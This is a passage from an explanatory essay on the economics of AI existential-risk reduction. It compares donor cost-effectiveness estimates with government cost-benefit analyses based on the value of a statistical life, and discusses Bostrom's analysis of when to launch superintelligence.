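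- a 5% relative cut in that risk each time total research effort doubles
- a 30% chance that the graduate's work would not have happened without them
- 90 billion people at stake, most of them not yet born.

About 8 billion of those people are alive now. Counting only them reduces the $5.1 million to about $450,000 a year, which is still more than nearly any graduate could donate.

The student also lowered the estimated value of health donations because advanced AI might arrive within a few years. A child saved by a donation would then die anyway if AI caused a catastrophe, and if AI went well, it might soon have cured the child without the donation. This adjustment raised the effective cost of saving a life from $4,000 to $5,400. It is reasonable in principle, because short timelines affect both sides of the comparison, but it was small compared with the other uncertainties.

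The 0.75% was a mistake. The student had attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member of the group replied that its estimate, from 2022, was 25%. The student could not say where the lower number had come from, and suspected they had not checked sources that an AI model helped them find. Using 25% would multiply the career's estimated value by roughly 33. The 5% came from a comment on an internet forum, and the student acknowledged that nobody had measured it.

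A more basic objection was that the calculator left out the chance of doing harm. One reader believed that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The student suggested weighting the possible outcomes by their probability. If there is a 90% chance that doubling the field cuts the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, the expected cut is 8%. The reader replied that adjusting the model mattered less than whether people considering the work could first explain why earlier research did harm and how they would avoid repeating it.

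*How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* values a delay directly, without estimating what research achieves. If AGI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and the population is 10 billion, delaying it by a day gives people an expected 1 billion extra days of life. At a health charity's price of about 50 cents per day of life, that is worth $500 million. With 8.3 billion people and $80 per life-year, it would be about $180 million. Both figures are upper limits on what to pay for a day's delay. A donor would still need to know whether anyone could buy one for less.

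These newer estimates use more recent forecasts of risk and better counts of researchers, but the relative reduction in risk from spending is still a guess, based on no better evidence than Lewis had in 2018.

### How much donors now spend on AI safety

Spending has grown quickly since Todd and Lifland wrote. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated in November 2026, gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Of the 2026 total, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expected to give $1 billion, the OpenAI Foundation $250 million, and Longview Philanthropy $200 million.

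The total is rough. It counts some money twice because one funder passes it to another. Coefficient Giving describes its $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, so part of it may go to dangers other than AI. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. But the total leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on safety.

Health charities could save about 370,000 people with $1.85 billion. To match that on average, AI safety donations would need to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.0045 percentage points in 2026. But this average is a poor guide to the effect of the next donation, which depends partly on the growth in spending.

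Suppose that the extra $100 million a year in the 80,000 Hours estimate would have doubled the field's budget, and that each doubling cuts the risk by a relative 1%. Doubling the 2026 budget would take another $1.85 billion a year. Over 30 years, with a 10% risk and 8.3 billion people, the cost per life would be about $6,700, slightly more than GiveWell's. If the danger will arrive within ten years, donors need to pay for only ten years, and the cost falls to about $2,200. This example assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone and that donors funded the best projects first. Under these assumptions, growth in spending alone could have removed most of the advantage Lifland found.

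### Counting the next few generations

In 2023, Laura Duffy of the research organisation Rethink Priorities made the most detailed comparison. She counted only people alive during the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until the grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren of today's young adults have died. She wanted to know whether existential risk would still be a top priority for someone who cared about the next few generations but distrusted predictions about the far future.

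Duffy did not try to estimate what real projects achieve. She invented 12 projects costing $100 million each, and varied the chance that a project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of the harm if it backfires, and the size of the benefit if it succeeds. Five of them show the pattern:

| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Expected cut in risk per $1 billion, in percentage points | Healthy life-years saved per $1,000 |
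|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.002 | 13 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.008 | 88 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 0.015 | 200 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 0.032 | 374 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 0.072 | 844 |

For comparison, $1,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, saves about 19 healthy life-years in Duffy's model. Project 1 does slightly worse and project 7 does 44 times better. Duffy treated any difference smaller than tenfold as too uncertain to matter. By that standard, a project is clearly better than nets if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion. She rated only three projects as implausible, those that cut the risk by more than 0.5 percentage points.

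Her results correspond to about 1.2 trillion life-years at stake, a little over three times the number that people alive today have left. Counting only the present generation would therefore cut these projects' estimated benefits by about two-thirds. Project 1 would save about 4 life-years per $1,000, project 3 about 28 and project 7 about 270. Only project 7 would still be more than ten times as good as nets.

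Including animal welfare can also change the ranking. If a hen's capacity for suffering and pleasure is, on average, 29% of a person's, which is close to Rethink Priorities' estimate, campaigns to free hens from cages save the equivalent of 1,132 human life-years per $1,000, more than any of the five projects in the table. If the capacity is 1% to 4%, the figure falls to 73, still almost four times the figure for nets.

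#### Donors who dislike risk

So far the comparison assumes a donor who cares only about the expected number of life-years. Projects 5 and 6 have the same range of possible benefits and the same chance of having an effect, but if project 5 has an effect, there is a 45% chance that it makes extinction more likely. This risk roughly halves the project's value to a risk-neutral donor. It can matter far more to risk-averse donors, and Duffy tested several kinds of risk aversion.

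Some donors want their own money to make a difference and strongly dislike wasting it or doing harm. Even project 6 looks unattractive to them, because its $100 million cuts the risk by an expected 0.0032 percentage points, which is only about one chance in 31,000 of preventing extinction. A slight aversion of this kind makes every project with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing. Projects with a 90% chance of a good effect still have positive value, but most of the plausible ones lose their clear advantage over nets.

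A donor might instead be satisfied with lowering the probability of extinction, whether or not extinction would otherwise have happened. If this donor gives extra weight to the chance that a project raises the risk, reliable projects do much better than under the first kind of aversion. Projects 6 and 7 still beat nets at the higher level of aversion Duffy tested. Project 1, with a low chance of any effect and a high chance of backfiring, typically becomes worse than doing nothing.

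Risk aversion can also favour work to prevent extinction, because extinction is one of the worst possible states of the world and some donors most want to avoid those. In Duffy's model, this preference raises the value of the projects relative to nets, but not enough to change her main comparisons. If the same donor is also strongly averse to making a catastrophe more likely, the riskiest projects again come out worse than doing nothing.

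## Working out what a government should spend

A donor who wants to save lives can look for the cheapest way to do it, but a government must first decide how much of its citizens' money to spend on safety. Citizens then can't spend that money on housing, holidays or anything else. Economists assess this tradeoff using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount of money a government treats as equal in value to preventing one expected death.

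### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,420 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The VSL is then $14.2 million, although nobody has paid that sum to save any particular person.

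The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year. Its figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has since raised it as prices and real incomes have grown.

Shulman and Thornley describe three ways economists measure the VSL. Economists look at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work, such as servicing nuclear reactors, at what people spend on products like smoke alarms and bike helmets, or at what people say in surveys they would pay to reduce their risk of death. US agencies rely mainly on wages, and European agencies mostly on surveys. None of these methods is precise, because workers may misjudge how dangerous a job is and survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation's main figure was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

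With a VSL, an analyst can turn expected deaths into a budget:

most worth spending = cut in risk × number of citizens × VSL

The United States has about 340 million people. A programme that cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save 34,000 American lives in expectation, so it would be worth up to $483 billion. Budgets calculated this way are large because the value of a statistical life is large and extinction would kill every citizen.

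The formula works only for small changes in risk. Someone who would pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death could not pay $1.42 million to remove a 1-in-10 chance. Multiplying a 10% risk of extinction by the VSL therefore gives a sum far larger than people could afford, but the formula is still reasonable for a programme that would slightly reduce that risk.

### Shulman and Thornley's programme

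Shulman and Thornley wanted to show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes, without appealing to longtermism. They considered AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together, and counted only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people.

Shulman and Thornley used Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over a century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. If the risk is the same every decade, that is 1.85% per decade. If a catastrophe killed 5 billion of 9 billion people, an average American would have a five in nine chance of dying in it, so each American's risk is about 1% per decade. They put that at about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

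They then proposed a ten-year programme of vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear agreements, and AI safety and governance. The listed costs add up to about $320 billion, and they allowed $400 billion. They assumed that the programme would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. With 330 million Americans, the calculation is:

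0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The last step is discounting. Governments give less weight to benefits that arrive later, partly because they could have invested the money in the meantime. Shulman and Thornley used 7% a year, the higher of the two rates that the White House regulatory office tells agencies to use. They also assumed that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade.

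About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Counting only those people reduces the benefit to $517 billion, which is still more than $400 billion, so the programme still passes.

#### The judgements behind the result

Several of these inputs are deliberately cautious. The $7 million is the bottom of the official range for 2021, and the authors' best guess for the programme's effect is 0.5 percentage points. With that effect, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

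The effect of the programme is the least certain input. To argue that a cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points is plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They think the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, and they call this a low bar. It looks higher when compared with the total risk of 1.85% from AI, pandemics and nuclear war, because a cut of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth of that risk, and the best guess of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter.

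The cautious version also has little room for error. Counting only Americans alive now, the programme has to cut the risk by at least 0.077 percentage points to be worth $400 billion. When the paper values years of healthy life instead of whole lives, at $100,000 a year, the benefit is $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold US researchers often use for medical treatments, the benefit would be about $206 billion, and the programme as a whole would not be worth its cost. The paper notes in response that the $50,000 figure dates from the 1990s and has no particular moral significance.

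Ord's 10% for AI is also a probability of existential catastrophe, which people might survive, but the calculation treats it as the probability of an event that kills at least 5 billion. This difference matters less because the calculation counts deaths among only 56% of people, which is close to Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would kill about half. But someone who expected nearly everyone to survive a takeover would have to remove most of AI's share of the risk.

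#### AI's part of the programme

AI accounts for up to $10 billion of the programme's cost, while more than nine-tenths of the listed spending is for biological threats, so the $646 billion is not an estimate of what AI safety is worth. Shulman and Thornley argue that the biological part would pay for itself even if it only prevented pandemics about as bad as COVID-19. One estimate put the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The programme could therefore be a good use of money even if the AI work achieved nothing.

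The AI work could also pass a cost-benefit test on its own. With the same cautious inputs, and counting only Americans alive now, spending $10 billion on it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 52,000. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the effect of the AI work separately.

### Jones's spending condition

The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

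Using the VSL leads to a similar result. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that would be about 5% of GDP a year. But this would be the right budget only if the money removed the whole risk, so Jones also needed to estimate how much spending reduces the risk.

A society should keep adding to its safety budget until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. Jones shows that this happens when:

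spending ÷ consumption = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it. Jones took an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

With an elasticity of 0.01, which is very low, doubling the budget would reduce a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. Jones had no measurements to support even this low figure, and put question marks beside both the elasticity and the risk. A January 2025 draft called spending 1.8% of GDP "likely optimal", but by March the wording was "could be optimal". The estimated optimal spending is proportional to each input, so an elasticity of 0.001 would reduce it to 0.18% of GDP.

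### Jones's full model

In the full model, one average person stands for everyone. This person cares only about their own consumption and survival, and gives up the same share of income every year for ten years. At the end of that time there is a single chance of extinction. Without any spending the risk is 1%. Half of it can't be removed at any price, and spending a full year's GDP removes half of the rest:

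remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^(years of GDP spent)

Spending one year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%. Jones also reduced the value of life to about 120 years of consumption, because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and because they value the future slightly less than the present. People value each dollar more as they have less money left, and someone living on half their income values the next dollar four times as much.

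With these inputs, Jones found that the best budget was 15.8% of GDP every year. He then changed one input at a time:

| Change | Best spending each year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
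| VSL is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

These budgets are much larger than 1.8% mainly because spending is more effective in the full model. At the 15.8% budget the elasticity is 0.275, more than 27 times the value in the simple calculation.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The starting risk varied from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the VSL from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

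Jones got the 8.1% by working out the best budget in each simulation for someone who knows all the inputs, then averaging those budgets. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing which simulation's inputs are correct, so its best choice may not be 8.1%.

The paper later became a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, with the same conclusions in its published abstract. In January 2026 Jones still recommended spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school. He said he could not give an exact figure, but that it should be "way bigger than anything we're spending now". *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner, also found that very large budgets were justified, and that in some cases people would do better not to develop the technology at all.

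### When the best budget is zero

Spending nothing is right when even the first dollar buys less safety than it is worth as consumption. In Jones's model this happens, approximately, when:

effect of a year's GDP × number of years × value of the removable risk < 1

The removable risk is 0.5%. Removing it is worth 0.5% of 120 years of consumption, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the risk, and the spending lasts ten years, so the result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. This is well above one, so the best budget is large.

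If the starting risk were 0.2% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if spending could remove only a tenth of the risk, or if spending a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable part. The superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction by 2100 is about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly. With that risk and Jones's other inputs, the best budget in the model is zero.

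#### Counting the full cost

That condition should not include the number of years. Ten years of spending removes more risk than one year, but it also costs ten times as much, and the two effects cancel out. Jones seems to have counted the benefit of all ten years but the cost of only one.

On his own inputs, spending a year's GDP, about $86,000 per person, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, less than a third of what it costs. The first dollars reduce the risk more than later ones, but the benefit is still less than the cost. Spending 1% of a year's GDP, or $860 per person, would cut the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, which is worth about $350 per person. That works out to about $25 million for each life saved.

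Without the extra factor of ten, the condition gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best budget with Jones's main inputs is zero. The 15.8% figure is correct for a risk of 10% over the decade, and the 8.3% figure for a risk of 5%. At $10 million a life, the first dollar is worth spending only if the risk is above about 2.5%. The best budget would be zero in more than four-fifths of the simulations, instead of a third.

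The simple condition needs the same correction, but it still supports a substantial budget. The 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, to be spent once, which comes to about $1,000 per American, or $34 billion a year for the whole country over ten years. By comparison, AI safety donors expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

The two calculations now disagree because they treat early spending differently. With a constant elasticity, the first few billion dollars do far more good per dollar than later ones, but in the full model they do hardly any more. The first $1 billion in the full model cuts the risk by about 0.00001 percentage points, which is a ninth of what Lewis assumed and about a three-thousandth of what Lifland did. The model may help assess programmes that cost trillions, but it can't be used to settle whether a government should spend its first $10 billion on AI safety.

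In slides from August 2025, Jones calls $100 billion of spending "straightforward to justify". A simpler way to check this uses only the VSL. At $10 million a life, the spending is justified if it saves at least 10,000 American lives on average, which means cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points, or one chance in 34,000. Deciding whether it would cut the risk by that much requires a judgement about what the money would buy.

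### What the money would buy

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called the paper "admirably bold" but questioned most of its inputs. Lashkari's conference slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (misdated 2023), mark the elasticity of 0.01 with a double question mark. The danger and the remedy are less clear with AI than they were during the pandemic, when people could see what they were paying for and whom it protected. Lashkari suggested climate change as a closer comparison and put current US spending on it at roughly 0.6–1.2% of GDP.

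Lashkari also doubted the surveys behind the risk estimates. The slides quote the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who criticised the survey by Grace and colleagues for focusing on how much people should worry instead of carefully analysing particular risks. Jones's 1% is well below that survey's median of 5%, so this criticism alone doesn't show that his input is too high. But correcting for the full cost raises the risk at which spending becomes worthwhile to about 2.5%, which makes the survey's reliability matter much more.

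Lashkari also asked whether a government can separate safety spending from the speed of AI development. In Jones's model, AI arrives on schedule and people pay to make it safer, but many real proposals would slow it down. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, arguing that the only known way to deal with superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right that only slowing AI would work, most of what people gave up for safety would be the benefits of having AI sooner, which a safety budget would not include. Gans overstates the case, since researchers do work on making AI systems safer without slowing them down, but nobody knows how much of the risk that work can remove.

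In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, measures the resources used for safety in computing power instead of dollars. Gan models a company that divides its computers between customers, research on stronger AI, and safety research. In one scenario, customers give up 11.5% of their services over 18 months, and the company uses that computing power for safety, much of it early on. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Gan built the scenario from other people's judgements about risk and does not present these numbers as forecasts, but they illustrate how far assumptions differ. Giving up about two months of service removes 32% or 44% of the risk in Gan's scenario, depending on where it starts, while spending an entire year's GDP removes a quarter of it in Jones's model.

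Lashkari also raised the problem that nobody knows the true probabilities. Some people respond by planning for the worst case they find plausible. If the size of the risk were the only uncertainty, this would raise the budget. But if they also assumed the worst about what spending achieves, they might spend nothing.

### Whether governments value extinction this way

Jones assumes, as do Shulman and Thornley, that the cost of everyone dying is the sum of the costs of each death. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tested this assumption against what the United States spends on asteroids. Since 2015 NASA has run a programme to find dangerous asteroids and learn to deflect them. Chevalier generously estimated its cost at $3 billion and guessed that it had halved the risk of an asteroid devastating the United States. That lowers the risk over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points, which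 saves an expected 4,000 or so of 340 million Americans. The government therefore paid about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method implies for a danger ten years away.

If the right value for a life saved were $0.75 million, Shulman and Thornley's programme would fail a cost-benefit test. It costs $400 billion and saves 181,500 Americans, which is $2.2 million per life before any discounting.

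Chevalier acknowledges other explanations for the low spending. People may find tiny probabilities hard to understand, and asteroid defence is popular. In a 2023 survey, 60% of American adults thought it should be NASA's highest priority. The calculation shows what the government spent on average, not the most it would have been willing to pay. If a cheap programme had already removed most of the danger, low spending would not be evidence that the government put a low value on lives. The asteroid figure is better evidence of what governments are likely to do than of what they should do.

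Chevalier was also concerned that each country would leave the spending to others. A person who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Preventing extinction, however, protects every country, including those that pay nothing. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing. With AI, a country might take advantage of another's restraint by developing the technology faster.

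Shulman and Thornley see the same fact as an opportunity. A programme that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious assumptions, but it could be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Each country would compare its share with the value of its own citizens' lives. That value differs between countries, and Chevalier notes that estimates of the VSL in Europe are about half those in the United States.

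### Two meanings of "worth it"

A value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million or more would justify a government paying millions to save one life, which looks absurd when GiveWell's charities can save one for about $5,000.

The two numbers are used for different decisions. The VSL is the most that people would give up in other spending to prevent one expected death among themselves. A government uses it to decide whether its citizens would be better off with more safety or more money to spend. The $5,000 is the cost of saving a life in some of the places where that is cheapest. A donor who has already decided to give the money away uses it to decide where the money will save the most people. The two numbers are compatible, because someone willing to pay $14.2 million for something could still prefer to pay $5,000.

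Spending on AI safety can be worthwhile for a government even when a donor could save more lives by giving elsewhere. Suppose that $1 billion cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, as in Lewis's estimate. That would save 340 American lives in expectation, at $2.9 million each. This is well below the value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million, so the US government should spend the money. Worldwide, the same $1 billion would save 8,300 lives in expectation, at about $120,000 each, but a donor could save 200,000 by giving it to health charities.

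A $1 billion programme is worth funding for the American government if it cuts the risk by only one chance in 4.8 million. To match health charities, it has to cut the risk by one chance in 41,500, about 116 times as much. The VSL is 2,840 times GiveWell's cost of saving a life, but the two thresholds differ by less because the government counts only Americans, who are about 4% of the people extinction would kill.

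The estimates compare as follows, without discounting. Only the figures from Jones and Lifland are for AI alone.

| Estimate | Cost per American life | Cost per life worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, first dollars with his main inputs | $25 million | $1 million |
| Lewis, all extinction risks | $2.9 million | $120,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cut of 0.1 percentage points | $2.2 million | $80,000 |
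| Shulman and Thornley, cut of 0.5 percentage points | $440,000 | $16,000 |
| Lifland, AI | $8,800 | $360 |
| Most it can cost and still pass | $14.2 million | $5,000 |

Shulman and Thornley's programme easily passes the government's test but fails the donor's, even using their best guess of its effect. Lifland's figures pass both, but they rely on an estimate of what safety spending achieves that he suspected was too optimistic.

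A government could also count the lives of foreigners. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration did so when it estimated the harm from carbon emissions. If the United States valued everyone's life at $14.2 million, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth $118 billion instead of $4.8 billion. But mosquito nets, which save a life for about $5,000, would then be worth about 2,840 times what they cost, so they would still rank ahead of any AI programme that spends more than that per life saved.

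Many other programmes pass the government's test, including some road safety measures and limits on air pollution. Shulman and Thornley think preventing catastrophes would save American lives more cheaply than many of these. If they are right, the government has a strong reason to spend more on AI safety than it does now. To show that AI safety should be the government's top priority, they would have to compare it with the best alternatives. That comparison requires a separate estimate of how many lives their $10 billion for AI would save, which they don't give.

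## Counting the deaths that advanced AI might prevent

An estimate that counts only people alive today should also include the deaths AI might prevent. A catastrophe could kill these people, but AI that worked as intended could cure diseases that would otherwise kill them. The number of deaths AI might cause isn't enough to determine whether people alive today would be better off with advanced AI sooner, later or never.

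Counting the deaths that AI might prevent matters most when someone proposes a delay. Moving a 10% risk of extinction from 2028 to 2048 lowers expected deaths from AI even if AI becomes no safer, because about 1.6 billion people alive today would die of other causes first. If safe AI would have saved most of them, the delay would cause far more deaths than it appeared to prevent.

### Bostrom's comparison

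The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tried to count both groups. His earlier papers helped found longtermism, but here he considered only people alive today. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, they have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumed that medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, it raises average life expectancy when:

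(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the 1,400 years would become 60 and the limit would fall to 33%. Using the more accurate average of 45 remaining years of life changes the limits only slightly, to 96.8% and 30.8%.

Bostrom suggested that people might tolerate an even higher probability of misaligned superintelligence, perhaps 100%, because it might not kill everyone. But this argument holds only if the survivors also live much longer. If a takeover killed half of all people and left the rest with the 40 years they would have had anyway, average remaining life expectancy would fall to 20 years. An AI that cared about people just enough to spare them might not extend their lives.

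Longer lives also made a large difference in an earlier economic model. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. If AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, the largest risk worth taking was 4.9% or 1.9%, depending on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Even infinite wealth raised these limits to only 7.1% and 2.6%. But if AI also halved death rates, so that people lived to 200 instead of 100, the limits with 10% growth rose to 29% and 26.5%. Extra years of life directly offset the years that extinction might take away, and they don't lose their value as extra money does.

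Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) includes people born later, so it doesn't describe the interests of the present generation alone. It also leaves out the options of waiting or paying for safety research. Houlden's extension of the paper added the option of a pause for safety work. It also allowed for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakened the case for accepting high risks.

### What longer lives do to the value of safety work

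Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point prevents 83 million expected deaths among the 8.3 billion people alive today, however long the survivors go on to live. The expected life-years saved, though, depend on their lifespans. If people would live another 40 years, the reduction saves 0.4 years per person, or 3.3 billion life-years in total. If they would live another 1,400 years, it saves 14 years per person, or 116 billion in total.

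Someone who expects AI to extend lives therefore has more reason to make it safe. But a child saved from malaria this year might also live for 1,400 years if superintelligence arrives soon and goes well, so the prospect of longer lives does not make AI safety 35 times better than health charities.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves 200,000 children, and each then has a 90% chance of a very long life. To match that, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to cut the risk by:

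(200,000 × 0.9) ÷ 8.3 billion = 0.0022 percentage points

With ordinary lifespans, the threshold in life-years was 0.0033 percentage points. Longer lives lower it by only about a third, because they raise the value of both kinds of work. They make a much larger difference when the money would otherwise go to something that doesn't keep people alive.

### What longer lives do to the cost of delay

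About 0.77% of the world's people die each year. In Bostrom's model, 0.07% would still die each year after a successful launch of advanced AI, so delaying the launch by a year would deprive about 0.7% of people of their chance of a much longer life. For the delay to benefit people alive today, it has to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. The required reduction is smaller when the risk is high, because an immediate launch would probably have killed many of the people who die during the delay.

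| Risk if people launch now | Cut needed from a one-year delay, in percentage points | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.70 | More than all of it |
| 1% | 0.69 | 69% |
| 10% | 0.62 | 6% |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.6% |

On these assumptions, if the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, no delay would be worthwhile, even if it removed the whole risk. If the risk is 10%, as Hubinger estimated, a one-year delay would have to remove about a sixteenth of it to be worthwhile. Two people who count only deaths among people alive today could therefore agree that AI safety research is valuable but disagree about a pause.

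Research that makes AI safer without slowing it down doesn't have to pass this test. But if Gans is right that slowing AI is the only way to reduce the risk, nearly all efforts to do so would have to pass it.

Bostrom also calculated how long to wait if safety work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. These are some of his results:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
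|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting achieves little when progress in reducing the risk is very slow, and a short wait is enough when progress is fast. The best delay also depends on how much people value distant years. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years.

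These delays are probably too short, because Bostrom gave everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. That matches an average of 40 years left to live, but it means that 2.5% of people die each year. The real death rate for people alive today starts at 0.77%, because most of them are decades from death, and rises to about 1% after a decade as they age. With those rates, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls 10% a year is about nine years instead of eight months.

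Bostrom suggested building the system quickly and then pausing before deploying it, an approach he called "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expected safety researchers to learn fastest once they could test the finished system. In one of his scenarios, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system exists, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when progress slows to 5% a year.

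He warned that real pauses could backfire if governments exempted military projects, development moved to less cooperative countries, or a temporary ban became permanent. He also wrote that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

### Whether people would get the longer lives

Nobody has shown that AI can stop people from ageing. The 1,400 years is what follows if death rates stay at a young adult's level for life, and it isn't a forecast from medical evidence. Yet doubting it lowers the acceptable risk less than one might expect. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a successful launch would bring such long lives, and that otherwise people would still have 40 years left. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be:

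(0.1 × 1,400) + (0.9 × 40) = 176 years

The limit would then be 77%. Even a 1% chance of such long lives would give a limit of 25%. As in the argument from 10^17 future lives, one very large and uncertain number determines most of the result. Anyone who excludes future generations because they distrust such numbers has the same reason to distrust this one.

People might also live longer without superintelligence. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom had modelled safety progress in great detail but never estimated the chance that ordinary medical research would extend lives in the next few decades. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said progress had been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which would be another reason to pause late instead of early.

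Even if the treatments worked, they might reach only a few people. If one person in ten received them, the average would again be 176 years and the limit 77%, but the other nine would face the risk and gain nothing. Malaria still kills 610,000 people a year even though a mosquito net costs about $6, so a new treatment might well not reach everyone.

Bostrom argued that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. For poor people, this depends on getting the treatments, and he did not examine how countries would share the benefits.

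Another commenter feared that whoever controlled the AI would use it to dominate everyone else forever, and that many people might end up worse off than dead. Bostrom's model has no outcome worse than death, so it can't account for this danger.

### Children and the survival of humanity

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves, and that they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents and grandparents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, so concern for relatives might roughly cancel out. He left the wish for human survival to a separate analysis, which he had not written.

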